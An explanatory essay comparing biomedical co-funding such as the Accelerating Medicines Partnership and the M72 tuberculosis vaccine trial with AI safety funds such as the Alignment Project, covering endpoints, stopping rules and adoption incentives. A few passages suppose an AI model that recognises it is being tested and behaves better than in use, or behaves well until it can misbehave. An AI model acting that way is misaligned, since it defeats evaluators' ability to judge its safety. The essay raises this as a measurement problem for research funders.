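# Biomedical co-funding as a model for AI safety research: where it fails and what carries over

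## The two kinds of co-funding being compared

Co-funding is an arrangement in which two or more funders of different kinds, such as a government agency, a charitable foundation and a company, jointly pay for one research programme. It is an old practice in medicine, where a public agency, a drug company and a patients' charity may all want to understand the same disease, but none wants to pay for all the research. Since 2023, governments, philanthropists and the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have begun to co-fund research on making those models safe, and medicine is an obvious place to look for an example.

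Donors in such a programme often pay an intermediary, a separate body that passes the money on to the agency or the researchers. Rules known as a firewall may keep a donor from choosing, supervising or reviewing the research it pays for. Some of the support may be in kind, meaning things other than money, such as chemical compounds, data, computing time or access to an AI model. Competing companies will generally fund research together only if it is precompetitive, meaning that they are content to share the results because none of them would sell those results.

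### The Accelerating Medicines Partnership

The Accelerating Medicines Partnership (AMP) is a standard American example of biomedical co-funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, launched it in February 2014 with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, the medicines regulator), ten drug companies and several non-profits.

The partners wanted to help companies choose better drug targets, the molecules in the body on which drugs act. A company picks a target early in development, and if the target turns out to have little to do with the disease, the company may learn this only after paying for large trials in patients. NIH puts the failure rate of drug development above 95 percent. It attributes 59 percent of failures in phase II trials and 52 percent in phase III, the late and expensive stages, to lack of efficacy. AMP would pay for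 research to find and confirm better targets, and for work on biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease and its progress. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, the partners added new biomarker measurements to prevention trials and paid for a large-scale analysis of patients' brain tissue.

The launch budget was $230 million over five years. NIH promised $118.9 million and industry $110.6 million, according to BioCentury's *Stakeholders launch target validation initiative*, so industry's part came to about 48 percent. The split was close to even in each disease area, on the figures in Managed Healthcare Executive:

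| Disease area | NIH | Industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | $67.6 million | $61.9 million | about $130 million |
| Type 2 diabetes | more than $30 million | about $28 million | about $58 million |
| Rheumatoid arthritis and lupus | about half | about half | almost $42 million |

Each company's contribution was small relative to its research budget. SciBX (2014) reported that the participating companies would each give $1–2 million a year on average, while their research budgets averaged about $5 billion. Some people close to the project also thought the total was too small. Magali Haas, who ran a brain-disease research alliance outside AMP, approved of the design but called it "woefully underfunded" for Alzheimer's. Sandra Raymond of the Lupus Foundation of America, an AMP member, said that $20 million would pay for a good deal of basic science but not for the tissue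 banks and very large patient groups the field would like.

The phrase "half from industry" needs some care because industry's $110.6 million included in-kind contributions. All the partners gave things other than money, such as scientists' time, expertise, technology and patient samples. One charity, the Geoffrey Beene Foundation Alzheimer's Initiative, set up patient registries and helped to recruit volunteers for trials. NIH's *Alzheimer's Disease*, a fact sheet last reviewed in December 2017, gives a later budget of $185.2 million for the Alzheimer's arm, with $162 million from NIH, $22.2 million from industry and $1 million from non-profits. Industry thus provided 12 percent of the money. It gave a further $40 million in kind, which NIH listed separately. Together, industry's contributions came to $62.2 million, almost exactly its launch figure of $61.9 million, but nearly two-thirds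 of that was not cash. NIH had meanwhile more than doubled its own contribution.

A second Alzheimer's round in 2021 had a similar balance. Combined commitments were more than $74.85 million (FNIH, *Foundation for the NIH announces Alzheimer's disease research initiative*, 2021), of which private partners committed about $13.45 million (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *NIH expands public-private partnership for Alzheimer disease research*).

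The intermediary is the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), which, despite its name, is not part of NIH. Under the law that established it, FNIH is a non-profit corporation and not an agency of the US government (Counsel Stack, *Establishment and duties of Foundation*). Its job is to find partners for NIH, raise money from them and manage their joint work.

David Wholley, an FNIH director, told SciBX that AMP's money would reach scientists in three ways. NIH would pay out its half through its normal grant process. The FNIH would hold the money from companies and charities, use some of it to top up NIH's grants, and pay out the rest itself. All the grants would go to scientists outside NIH.

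A company that gives money through the FNIH may face a fairly solid firewall between itself and the science, or hardly any, depending on who manages the project. In slides from 2024, the FNIH distinguishes programmes that NIH manages from those it manages itself. When NIH manages a programme, it applies its usual funding rules and supervises the science, and the role of private partners varies. When the FNIH manages a programme, it makes the grants and contracts, and private partners sit on the project team that supervises the science. Large partnerships combine the two arrangements.

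The FNIH also screens donors. Its *Donor and Funding Partner Selection Criteria* exclude anonymous gifts, tobacco money (unless it comes from a court settlement) and anything that would compromise the credibility of the research. Even so, some NIH partnerships have had problems because of their donors.

AMP has no firewall between its funders and its strategy, and its founders did not want one. Each disease area has a steering committee with members from the organisations that pay for it. The Alzheimer's committee includes NIH, the FNIH, the FDA, the companies and the non-profits. It checks progress against milestones, which are results that must be delivered by a set date for funding to continue. USAgainstAlzheimer's, a charity that helped to fund the work, also took a seat on the committee. An Executive Committee above the steering committees develops and approves ideas for new projects.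 *Leadership + Governance* lists its twelve members from a time when Lawrence Tabak was standing in as NIH director: eight NIH officials, three research executives from Pfizer, Sanofi and Janssen, and the head of the non-profit Genetic Alliance. Tabak and the Pfizer executive, Mikael Dolsten, were co-chairs.

Industry's seats affected which diseases AMP studied from the start. The planners had meant to include schizophrenia, and Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told an interviewer that they had worked out a whole research design for it. Too few companies considered the disease a high enough priority, so AMP went ahead without it. Roche, which had been interested mainly in schizophrenia, stayed out. AMP added a schizophrenia project later. The episode can be read as donors setting a public agency's agenda. Bill Chin of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the industry's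 trade association, thought instead that the companies' early involvement made the research more likely to address the right questions, because the companies would have to use the answers.

Ten competitors can accept such an arrangement because the research is precompetitive. The partners agree to make the data and analyses public, and each company is then free to develop its own drug from them. Medical Xpress' *Ten pharmaceutical giants join US research initiative* (2014) says that "data and early-stage research will be shared", and the companies compete afterwards, over commercial drugs. Firms that paid nothing also benefit. Elias Zerhouni, then head of research at Sanofi and a former NIH director, thought small biotechnology companies should save their money and not join.

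The boundary between precompetitive and competitive work is a convention that can change. Wholley said that drug companies once regarded what they learned from the genome as a competitive asset, but that by 2014 they competed over the therapy and the compound instead. The FNIH's criteria for taking on a partnership now include that the work is precompetitive, that it addresses a large unmet medical need, that no single organisation could do it as well alone, and that senior executives support it.

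AMP began as a pilot. By autumn 2024, the FNIH counted $834 million in money and in-kind contributions over ten years, from 16 NIH institutes and programmes, 34 industry partners and 37 non-profits. AMP's projects by then included work on Parkinson's disease, heart failure and gene therapies for very rare disorders.

### AI safety research and the Alignment Project

AI safety research is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm nobody intended. A central part of it is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model on very large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. They correct the model with further training and then test it, but a model that behaves well in the tests may behave differently elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute,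 a government body that studies these risks, thinks today's methods of training and control are probably insufficient for more powerful future systems. Safety researchers also design evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Much of this work depends on access to models from frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable models of their time.

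The Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, as the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* records, and more backers had joined by February 2026:

| Kind of backer | At launch, July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government and public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' AI Safety Institute |
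| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies, investment funds and a research institute | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The newcomers brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In its two announcements, the government gave a figure for only one other backer, Amazon Web Services, whose contribution was up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. These credits are prepaid time on a company's servers. They are the most common in-kind contribution in this field because experiments on large AI models need more computing power than most universities can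 buy. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of the Alignment Project the technology companies funded, as they can for the drug companies' share of AMP.

In-kind support can also exceed the public money it accompanies. In October 2026 the UK government put £100 million into a laboratory for AI biosecurity (protection against biological threats). OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million in credits and access to their models rather than cash, as Stan reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

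The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and made 60 awards of between £50,000 and £1 million. In one of the funded projects, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

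Applications go to the government rather than to a separate foundation. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage procedure. Applicants first send a short expression of interest, which the Institute judges on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the quality of the team. Those who pass get a research sponsor, an expert who helps them turn the idea into a full proposal over four weeks. A panel that excludes the sponsors then assesses the proposal. Each funder in the coalition, whether a company or a government, may also review and score it by its own criteria, and the final decisions take those reviews into account. Donors can therefore influence which research is chosen, which a firewall, as defined above, would prevent. Successful applicants receive cash, computing credits or both, with the cash normally paid monthly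 in arrears once they have reported on their milestones.

It is uncertain whether the fund will make further awards. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications. In *The Alignment Project*, it says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but it expects to run other academic grant schemes.

### The AI Safety Fund

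The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller, and no government pays into it. It dates from October 2023 and has a little over $10 million, less than a twentieth of AMP's launch budget. The donors were four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic funders (Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the individual donor Jaan Tallinn). Three of the companies and Schmidt Sciences also back the Alignment Project.

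The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, which its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes as an "industry-supported non-profit". The Forum works on severe risks to public safety, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Its fund pays for independent research on reducing these risks and on standard evaluations that people outside the companies can run.

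At first the Meridian Institute, a non-profit separate from the fund's donors, managed the money. When the first grants went out in April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian's grant-making arm the fund's "independent administrator". Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. Neither organisation has attributed the change to a dispute over the research, but it put an association of AI companies in charge of a fund that pays for research on the risks of those companies' products. After two rounds of grants, the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects aimed at urgent obstacles in the field. It named more grantees in December 2025 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

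### When a precedent transfers

On paper, the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund resemble AMP in having several kinds of funder, a shared budget, in-kind contributions and a body that awards grants. This is weak evidence that they will work as AMP was meant to, because co-funding carries over to a new field only if the five conditions that made it work also hold there.

The funders need to agree on a goal. Medical researchers can often state theirs as an endpoint, an outcome chosen in advance that determines whether a study succeeds. For a product, they may write a target product profile, which lists the properties a medicine or vaccine must have to be worth developing.

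Someone also has to adopt the result. AMP makes no drugs, and Wholley acknowledged that a new target would leave the companies with "an awful lot of work" still to do.

The donors' interests must be compatible with the research, whatever the results. Otherwise there is a conflict of interest, because someone who can influence the research gains or loses by its result.

The work must have enough time to finish while it is still useful. In AI, this depends partly on timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

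Finally, enough of the money has to be independent of the industry whose products are under study. Even when researchers are honest, a funder can shift a field's findings just by supporting those whose methods already tend to produce results that suit it, which is called industrial selection.

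## Agreeing in advance what counts as success

Medical funders usually agree in writing on what a product should achieve, years before anyone knows whether it will work. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects many of these written goals in its *Target Product Profile Directory*, for diseases that offer companies little profit. The target product profiles in the directory give both minimal and optimal characteristics. An earlier document, the preferred product characteristics, describes the public health goal and the features WHO would like to see. When WHO writes a profile, it consults the people who would use the product, such as patients and managers of health programmes, and opens the draft to public comment for at least a month. It considers comments from product developers separately.

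WHO's preferred characteristics for a tuberculosis (TB) vaccine include 50 percent efficacy in adolescents and adults, meaning that it would halve the rate of disease. For a vaccine given to newborns, the figure is 80 percent, according to *The potential impact of novel tuberculosis vaccines on health equity*.

Developers then test a candidate vaccine in the laboratory and in animals (the preclinical phase), check its safety in a small number of people (phase 1), look for signs that it works (phase 2) and finally run a trial large enough to convince a regulator (phase 3). Each phase has its own endpoint, and a candidate normally goes no further if it misses one.

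### The M72/AS01E trial

The TB vaccine M72/AS01E (M72) is now in phase 3 trials. TB killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024. The only existing vaccine, BCG, dates from 1921 and gives adults little protection against TB of the lungs, the most common form. Many people carry the bacterium for years without becoming ill, and M72 is meant to stop these latent infections from becoming active disease.

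The drug company GSK developed the TB vaccine M72 from the early 2000s with two non-profits, Aeras and the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI). They tested it in phase 2b on 3,573 adults with latent TB infections in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia, giving half the vaccine and half a placebo. After an average of 2.3 years, 10 people in the vaccine group had developed TB of the lungs, against 22 in the placebo group. *Phase 2b placebo-controlled trial of M72/AS01E candidate vaccine to prevent active tuberculosis* puts the efficacy at 54 percent. *Clinical Development of New TB Vaccines* reports 13 cases against 26 by the end of three years, an efficacy of about 50 percent.

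The result was close to what WHO had asked for, but it rested on very few cases. The 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) ran from 2.9 to 78.2 percent in the first analysis, so a vaccine that hardly worked could have produced the same result by chance.

The phase 3 trial, which is meant to settle the matter, will cost an estimated $550 million. In *Funding for late-stage development of a tuberculosis vaccine candidate*, the British health foundation Wellcome promised up to $150 million, about 27 percent, and the Gates Foundation the remaining $400 million or so. The programme also has backers that are not philanthropies. GSK supplies the adjuvant, the ingredient that strengthens the immune response, and several governments helped pay for the earlier research.

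The Gates Medical Research Institute (Gates MRI), a non-profit subsidiary of the Gates Foundation, runs the trial, so the larger donor is very close to the research it funds, without the kind of firewall described earlier. The protocol provides most of the protection against donor influence. Neither the participants nor the investigators know who received the vaccine, and the rules for counting cases and declaring success were set before any results.

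*A Phase 3, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, multicenter, clinical trial* (Dagnew, 2025) counts someone as a case only if they have at least one symptom from a list (such as an unexplained cough, fever or weight loss) and at least two positive laboratory tests for the bacterium, from samples taken before treatment begins. A "trace positive" result does not count. A looser definition, which requires only one positive test, serves as a check on the main result.

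The main analysis covers participants who had a latent infection and no HIV when they joined. According to the *Project Brief* (2025) from Wits RHI, one of the South African research centres taking part, the trial meets its primary objective if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for efficacy is above 10 percent. The researchers plan to run this analysis after 110 confirmed cases. By a rough calculation, with two groups of equal size, the trial would meet this objective only if no more than about 41 of the 110 cases were in the vaccine group, which corresponds to an observed efficacy of about 40 percent. M72 could therefore succeed in the trial and still fall short of WHO's preferred 50 percent. The phase 2b result, with its lower end of 2.9 percent, would have failed this test.

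In *Design and feasibility considerations for a phase 3 efficacy trial*, Dagnew, Noble and colleagues explain the choice of 110 cases. They simulated the trial assuming the vaccine's true efficacy was 55 percent. With 110 cases, the trial would have at least a 90 percent chance of ruling out an efficacy of 10 percent or less. Collecting that many cases would probably take three and a half to four years. Ruling out 25 percent or less would take 185 cases and five and a half to six years. They also considered testing whether M72 prevents disease in people without a latent infection, but so few of them fall ill that a separate trial would need about 134,800 participants. The funders therefore knew before the trial began which questions it would not answer.

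The trial was originally planned for 26,000 participants, but Gates MRI reduced that to 20,000 in February 2024. Enrollment opened the following month and was full by April 2025, with people aged 15 to 44 at 54 sites in Indonesia, Kenya, Malawi, South Africa and Zambia. Each participant received two injections a month apart. Gates MRI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that researchers will follow them for up to four years. Gates MRI expects results in late 2028 and, if they are good, applications to regulators from 2029.

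### The arithmetic of a staged portfolio

M72 is one of the few TB vaccines to get this far. A funder who starts earlier has to back several candidates and expect most of them to fail, and medicine has enough experience of failure to estimate the cost. Young, Bekele and colleagues (2020), in *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, used a financial model with an assumed cost, length and success rate for each phase. For "complex" vaccines, those that need a new approach, their assumptions give the following results for ten candidates entering preclinical work:

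| Phase | Candidates entering | Cost per candidate | Total cost | Chance of passing | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 10 | $16.6 million | $166 million | 41% | 4.1 |
| Phase 1 | 4.1 | $2.5 million | $10 million | 50% | 2.05 |
| Phase 2 | 2.05 | $13.9 million | $28 million | 22% | 0.45 |
| Phase 3 | 0.45 | $223 million | $101 million | 64% | 0.29 |

The portfolio costs about $305 million and produces 0.29 vaccines on average, which comes to a little under $1.1 billion per vaccine. If the ten candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting at least one vaccine is about 25 percent. A candidate that passes every phase takes twelve and a half years.

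Most of the saving comes from dropping candidates when their results are poor. If the funder paid for all ten candidates to go through all four phases regardless of the results, it would spend $2.56 billion for the same expected 0.29 vaccines.

The figures are much worse for TB. Young and colleagues put vaccines for TB, HIV and malaria in a separate "unprecedented" class, with the same costs but a 5 percent chance of passing phase 2 and a 40 percent chance of passing phase 3. Ten such candidates would cost about $228 million and produce 0.04 vaccines on average, or one for every $5.6 billion. The two lower success rates came from the Gates Foundation, which based each on only about 10 to 25 data points.

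Such estimates can vary greatly between sources. IAVI's *Towards a proposal for a novel TB vaccine R&D financing initiative* applied the same model to the TB pipeline but classed M72 as a "simple" vaccine. In Young and colleagues' table, that change alone raises the chance of passing phase 3 from 40 to 71 percent. The actual M72 trial will cost about two and a half times the $223 million that the model assumes. For drugs and other therapies, *The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a success rate of around 10–15 percent for preclinical projects, several times the 2.9 percent that the table implies for a complex vaccine.

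Even so, people can check these numbers against records. In *Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns*, Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,618 vaccine trials registered between 2012 and 2022 and found that 579, or 35.8 percent, led to a further phase or to approval. They warn that some trials may appear to have failed only because the registry was updated late. They could make this count because a trial, a phase and an approval mean much the same thing from one vaccine to the next.

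In alignment research, a funder could report its costs but little else. The Alignment Project, for example, could calculate an average cost per award but not a cost per solution, because nobody has agreed on what would count as a solution.

In alignment research, even identifying the "candidate" to be tested is difficult. A vaccine stays the same substance from phase 1 to phase 3, whereas an alignment proposal may be a training method, a theory or a programme of work that researchers revise every few months. The field also has no accepted series of phases in which passing one test makes success in the next more likely by a known amount. A method that works on a small model may not work on a much larger one, which may not exist yet.

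AI safety also has no counterpart to biomedical success rates. Estimating a success rate requires counting past projects that reached the end, and no alignment method has reached an end comparable to the approval of a vaccine. A funder could ask experts for their guesses, but has no record of finished projects to check them against. The failures may also be closely linked. For instance, if several methods depend on people being able to follow a model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning misleads them could cause all of those methods to fail at once. Backing ten such methods would then give much less protection than backing ten that fail independently.

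### Why AI safety has no agreed endpoint

Rival approaches are normal in medicine too. Wellcome counted 17 TB vaccine candidates in development when it announced its funding for M72, and they do not all work in the same way. But researchers can compare them by counting how many people fall ill.

The projects in the Alignment Project share no such measure. LawZero might consider its system a success if people can follow and check the exchange between its two components. The economists at Yale and MIT might want a theorem about incentives, and the Stanford team might want a training run that turns out as predicted. All of them could meet their own criteria without settling whether a powerful model would be safe to use.

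Part of the disagreement is over what evidence would show that a system is aligned. One approach is to put a model in many difficult situations and record what it does. The usual objection is that tests can cover only a small part of the situations that will arise in use, and that the most dangerous ones may be ones nobody has thought of. Some researchers therefore want to examine the computations inside the model, and others want to prove mathematically that it will stay within certain limits. But evidence from inside a model is useful only if researchers interpret it correctly, and a proof applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold for that system. A funder who chose one of these kinds of evidence as the endpoint would be taking a side in the dispute.

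The definition of alignment adds a further difficulty because it refers to what developers and users intend, and they may intend different things. For example, a user might ask for help that the developer has told the model to refuse. A test would then have to specify whose intentions count, because a refusal does what the developer intended but not what the user wanted.

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Test questions often have an artificial style or describe a situation too convenient to be real, and a capable model can pick up on such signs. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test overstates its safety. Vaccine trials have no close parallel, because the bacterium can't respond to the fact that a trial is under way. The M72 trial does have a related problem, which it handles through blinding, since people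 who knew they had the vaccine might report symptoms differently. Because an AI model reads the test itself, testers have to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use, which becomes harder as models improve.

The most basic difference is in the outcome being measured. The M72 researchers will get their answer by waiting until 110 people have fallen ill with tuberculosis, which doctors can usually cure. AI safety research is partly about harms so severe that nobody could responsibly wait for them to happen. Researchers can count smaller failures, such as a model ignoring an instruction or helping with a minor fraud, but they then have to assume that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of large ones. That assumption may be reasonable for some harms, but it is weakest for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

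### Safety scores that rise with ability

Funders might try to avoid these disputes by using benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that give each model a score. A grant's goal could then be simple, such as a higher score for truthfulness. *Safetywashing* (2024) identified a serious problem with this idea. It examined dozens of models and safety benchmarks to measure how closely safety scores correlated with the models' general capabilities and with their training compute, the amount of computing used to train them. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities.

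A high correlation here means that ranking the models by safety score gives much the same order as ranking them by capability. A company could then raise its safety score by training a more capable model, without doing any safety research. The study's title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. The study proposes "differential safety progress" as a better goal, meaning technical improvements that raise a model's safety more than its other qualities.

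A funder needs to know what its grant added. If the score would have risen anyway with the next model, the funder has paid for an improvement that would have happened without the grant. The correlations don't rule out that the improvement is real. If more capable models do give fewer false answers, they are safer in that respect, whatever the cause.

A vaccine trial handles the same problem with a placebo group. TB rates can fall because of better housing or treatment, and comparing the two groups removes such effects. The equivalent in AI would be to train two copies of the same model, apply the safety method to only one, and compare their safety and general ability. This is feasible for many training methods and makes a rising benchmark score much easier to interpret.

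*Safetywashing* is more than two years old, and newer models have overtaken the ones it tested, so a funder would have to measure its correlations again on current models before relying on any particular benchmark. The study also offers no simple way to pick good benchmarks. It acknowledges that a low correlation with ability doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful, and a set of badly written questions could have a low correlation too.

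### Where the contrast is weaker

Some AI safety work has clear deliverables. A funder can check whether a standard evaluation, such as those the AI Safety Fund pays for, exists and gives consistent results. One could also write a target product profile for it. The minimal requirement might be that two independent teams get the same result from the same model. The optimal requirement might be that the evaluation finds, at a stated rate, faults that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The researchers know what those faults are, so they can check whether the evaluation found them.

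Similarly, if a security tool is supposed to stop outsiders from stealing a model, a funder can hire people to try to steal it. Success is easiest to judge for mathematical proofs, since a computer can check many of them line by line.

A good component of safety may contribute less than its funders hope. For example, an evaluation can be excellent at finding planted faults but miss those that arise naturally. Tuberculosis researchers face a comparable choice about what to measure. *Designing tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials* explains that a trial can test whether a vaccine prevents infection, active disease or the return of disease after a cure. Trials of infection are feasible and relatively cheap, and can show that a vaccine has a biological effect. But using them to guide vaccine development carries risks, and preventing infection is different from preventing illness.

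Medicine has also spent large sums on diseases whose endpoints were in dispute. In Alzheimer's disease, clumps of the protein amyloid build up in the brain, and researchers argued for decades over whether removing them would help patients. In 2021 the FDA approved the drug aducanumab because it reduced amyloid, even though its two phase 3 trials had produced conflicting evidence on whether it slowed patients' decline. Later drugs of the same type, such as lecanemab, slowed decline only modestly. Public and private funders kept paying for research throughout the argument, and AMP's Alzheimer's arm spent part of its budget finding better biomarkers.

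AMP is in this respect a fairer comparison for alignment than the M72 trial, which followed about twenty years of work on one vaccine. Funders can co-fund a field before it has an agreed endpoint, and can make the search for one part of the programme. The comparison is still limited, because alignment researchers lack an equivalent to the final measure in Alzheimer's research that they could safely wait for. Both sides of the amyloid dispute agreed that what mattered in the end was whether patients kept their memory and could look after themselves, and a long enough trial could measure that.

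### Stopping rules and payment for information

Before a project begins, the funder and the researchers can write down a result that would end the funding, even if they have no definition of alignment. For a new training method, they might stop if a model does no better with the method than without it, or if the advantage disappears when they repeat the experiment on a larger model. They can also agree in advance on how they will analyse the results, as the M72 researchers did, so that nobody can choose the most flattering measure afterwards.

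Stopping rules can also be too strict. *Tuberculosis vaccines* (2019), an essay on the phase 2b result for M72, points out that early studies could not reliably predict whether a TB vaccine would protect people. A funder who had insisted on strong early evidence of protection would probably have abandoned M72 before the trial that provided it. In exploratory alignment research, where early tests are at least as unreliable, a rule should probably end a project only if the project fails a test that its own researchers consider decisive.

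Funders also need a plan for success. According to the same essay, nobody had planned further investment in M72 when the good result arrived. The phase 3 trial opened nearly five years later. Funders could shorten such a gap by agreeing in advance which result would release the next, larger grant. Alignment researchers have more reason than most to want this, because the models they study may soon be out of date.

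Paying for information can also work without an agreed final product. In the portfolio above, a phase 2 trial costs $13.9 million and has a 78 percent chance of showing that the funder should not spend $223 million on phase 3. The trial saves about $174 million on average, provided that it never rejects a good vaccine, so it is worth paying for even though the vaccine will probably fail.

The same calculation for an alignment project needs only the price of the test, the price of the next stage and the chance that the test will change the decision. Suppose a £50,000 pilot study comes before a £1 million project. These amounts match the smallest and largest awards in the Alignment Project's first round. The pilot pays for itself if it has more than a 5 percent chance of rightly stopping the larger project. A panel of experts would still have to estimate that chance, but it can do this far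 more easily for a single experiment than it can judge whether a research agenda will make AI safe.

Agreeing in advance what counts as success works only if milestones like those in the Alignment Project's grants reward a completed test, whatever its result. If a milestone is "show that the method improves safety", a team with a negative result has a reason to delay or to look for a more favorable benchmark. The team would be paid for either result if the milestone were "run the agreed comparison and publish the result", and the funder would learn whether to continue.

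## Who buys or adopts the result

Even a result that meets its agreed measure is useless until someone adopts it. In medicine, most of the steps between a good trial and a patient are already in place. A regulator such as the FDA can approve the product, and health systems, insurers or international donors can then buy it. A patent keeps rivals from copying it for some years, and a licence can divide the rights and income between partners. A drug company that joins AMP therefore knows how a better drug target could eventually earn it money, although most targets won't.

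This works less well for diseases of poor countries, where patients and governments can pay little. Foundations and governments then pay for much of the development and ask in return for access terms, which are promises about where the product will be available and at what price.

### The licence for M72

GSK had a promising TB vaccine, M72, after the phase 2b trial but no rich market for it, since low- and middle-income countries report over 97 percent of TB cases. In January 2020 it licensed the vaccine to Gates MRI, which took over development. Philip Thomson, GSK's president of global affairs, said the company would focus on science and research and work with partners on development and delivery.

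Under the licence, GSK did not have to pay for the phase 3 trial. GSK kept the adjuvant and also uses a version of it in its profitable shingles vaccine. The TB vaccine in its present form requires that adjuvant, so GSK still has some influence over the vaccine's supply and cost.

The partners described the licence's territory differently. GSK wrote "low-income countries with high TB burdens", but the Gates Foundation's *The Bill & Melinda Gates Medical Research Institute obtains license* (2020) says only "countries with high TB burdens". South Africa and Indonesia, which both have trial sites, are middle-income countries, so the difference could affect millions of people. The partners later said they want local manufacturers in both countries to join the supply chain, which suggests that the wider description is right.

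In July 2026 Gates MRI chose the Serum Institute of India to make the vaccine's main component if the trial succeeds. The Serum Institute expects to invest more than $100 million of its own money, two years before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. It also has a separate agreement with GSK for the adjuvant. Gates MRI calls affordability a "shared priority" of the partners but doesn't state a price or a price ceiling. It also refers to their commitment to "global access", which in the Gates Foundation's funding agreements normally means an affordable price for the people in developing countries who most need the product. The public terms are therefore fairly vague on price, but named companies have agreed to make and supply the vaccine.

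Gates and Wellcome are paying for the M72 research in advance, so they lose their money if the vaccine fails. A funder can instead promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, an arrangement called an advance market commitment. The developer then bears the cost of failure. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* (Pinsent, 2024) gives the example of pneumococcal disease, which killed hundreds of thousands of people a year in the 2000s, mostly in countries that could not pay for new vaccines. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of each dose of vaccines that met a specification called a target product profile.

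### From an alignment paper to a working model

If a team with an Alignment Project grant finds a training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users, the team owns the intellectual property, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The Project receives a royalty-free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, so a frontier AI company could probably use the method without paying.

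The company's researchers would first have to reproduce the result on their own model, which is probably much larger than the one the team used. They would check whether the method makes the model slower, more expensive to run or worse at other tasks. Then they would have to fit it into the rest of the training and persuade managers with a release date to meet that it should be used. They would repeat much of this for the next model. The company can drop the method at any of these points without asking anyone.

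The Alignment Project judges practical use by whether outputs are clear, tangible and relevant to real needs, but its terms don't oblige any company to adopt the results, including companies that help pay for them. Company donors may still be more willing to try a method if their staff reviewed the original proposal.

A drug company has much less choice about safety testing, because it can't sell a new medicine without it. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician, estimates that safety and quality measures take 50–90 percent of drug development budgets but only a low single-digit percentage at AI companies. These figures are rough, because the first includes spending on failed candidates and on trials of whether a drug works, and the second relies partly on unnamed insiders. Still, a large difference is to be expected, since American AI companies need no comparable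 approval to release a model.

### When a company adopts a safeguard

A company that cares only about profit will adopt a safeguard if its own gain (*g*) plus the penalties it expects to avoid (*p*) exceeds the cost (*c*), or *g* + *p* > *c*. In an example with invented numbers, a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The accident would do $50 billion of harm to people outside the company, so the public gains an average of $250 million a year (0.5 percent of $50 billion).

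The company would lose $2 billion of business after such an accident, so the lower risk is worth $10 million a year to it. Customers who value safety bring in another $12 million, for a total gain of $22 million. The safeguard costs $40 million, of which $15 million is extra computing and $25 million is sales lost to rivals whose models run faster without it. The company would be $18 million worse off, so it doesn't adopt the safeguard, although the public gain is more than six times the cost.

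| Situation (millions of dollars a year) | Own gain | Avoided penalties | Cost | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 22 | 0 | 40 | −18 |
| Company must pay for 10% of the harm | 22 | 25 | 40 | +7 |
| $100 million fine, with a 20% chance of detection | 22 | 20 | 40 | +2 |
| Research halves the computing cost | 22 | 0 | 32.5 | −10.5 |
| Research removes the slowdown | 22 | 0 | 15 | +7 |

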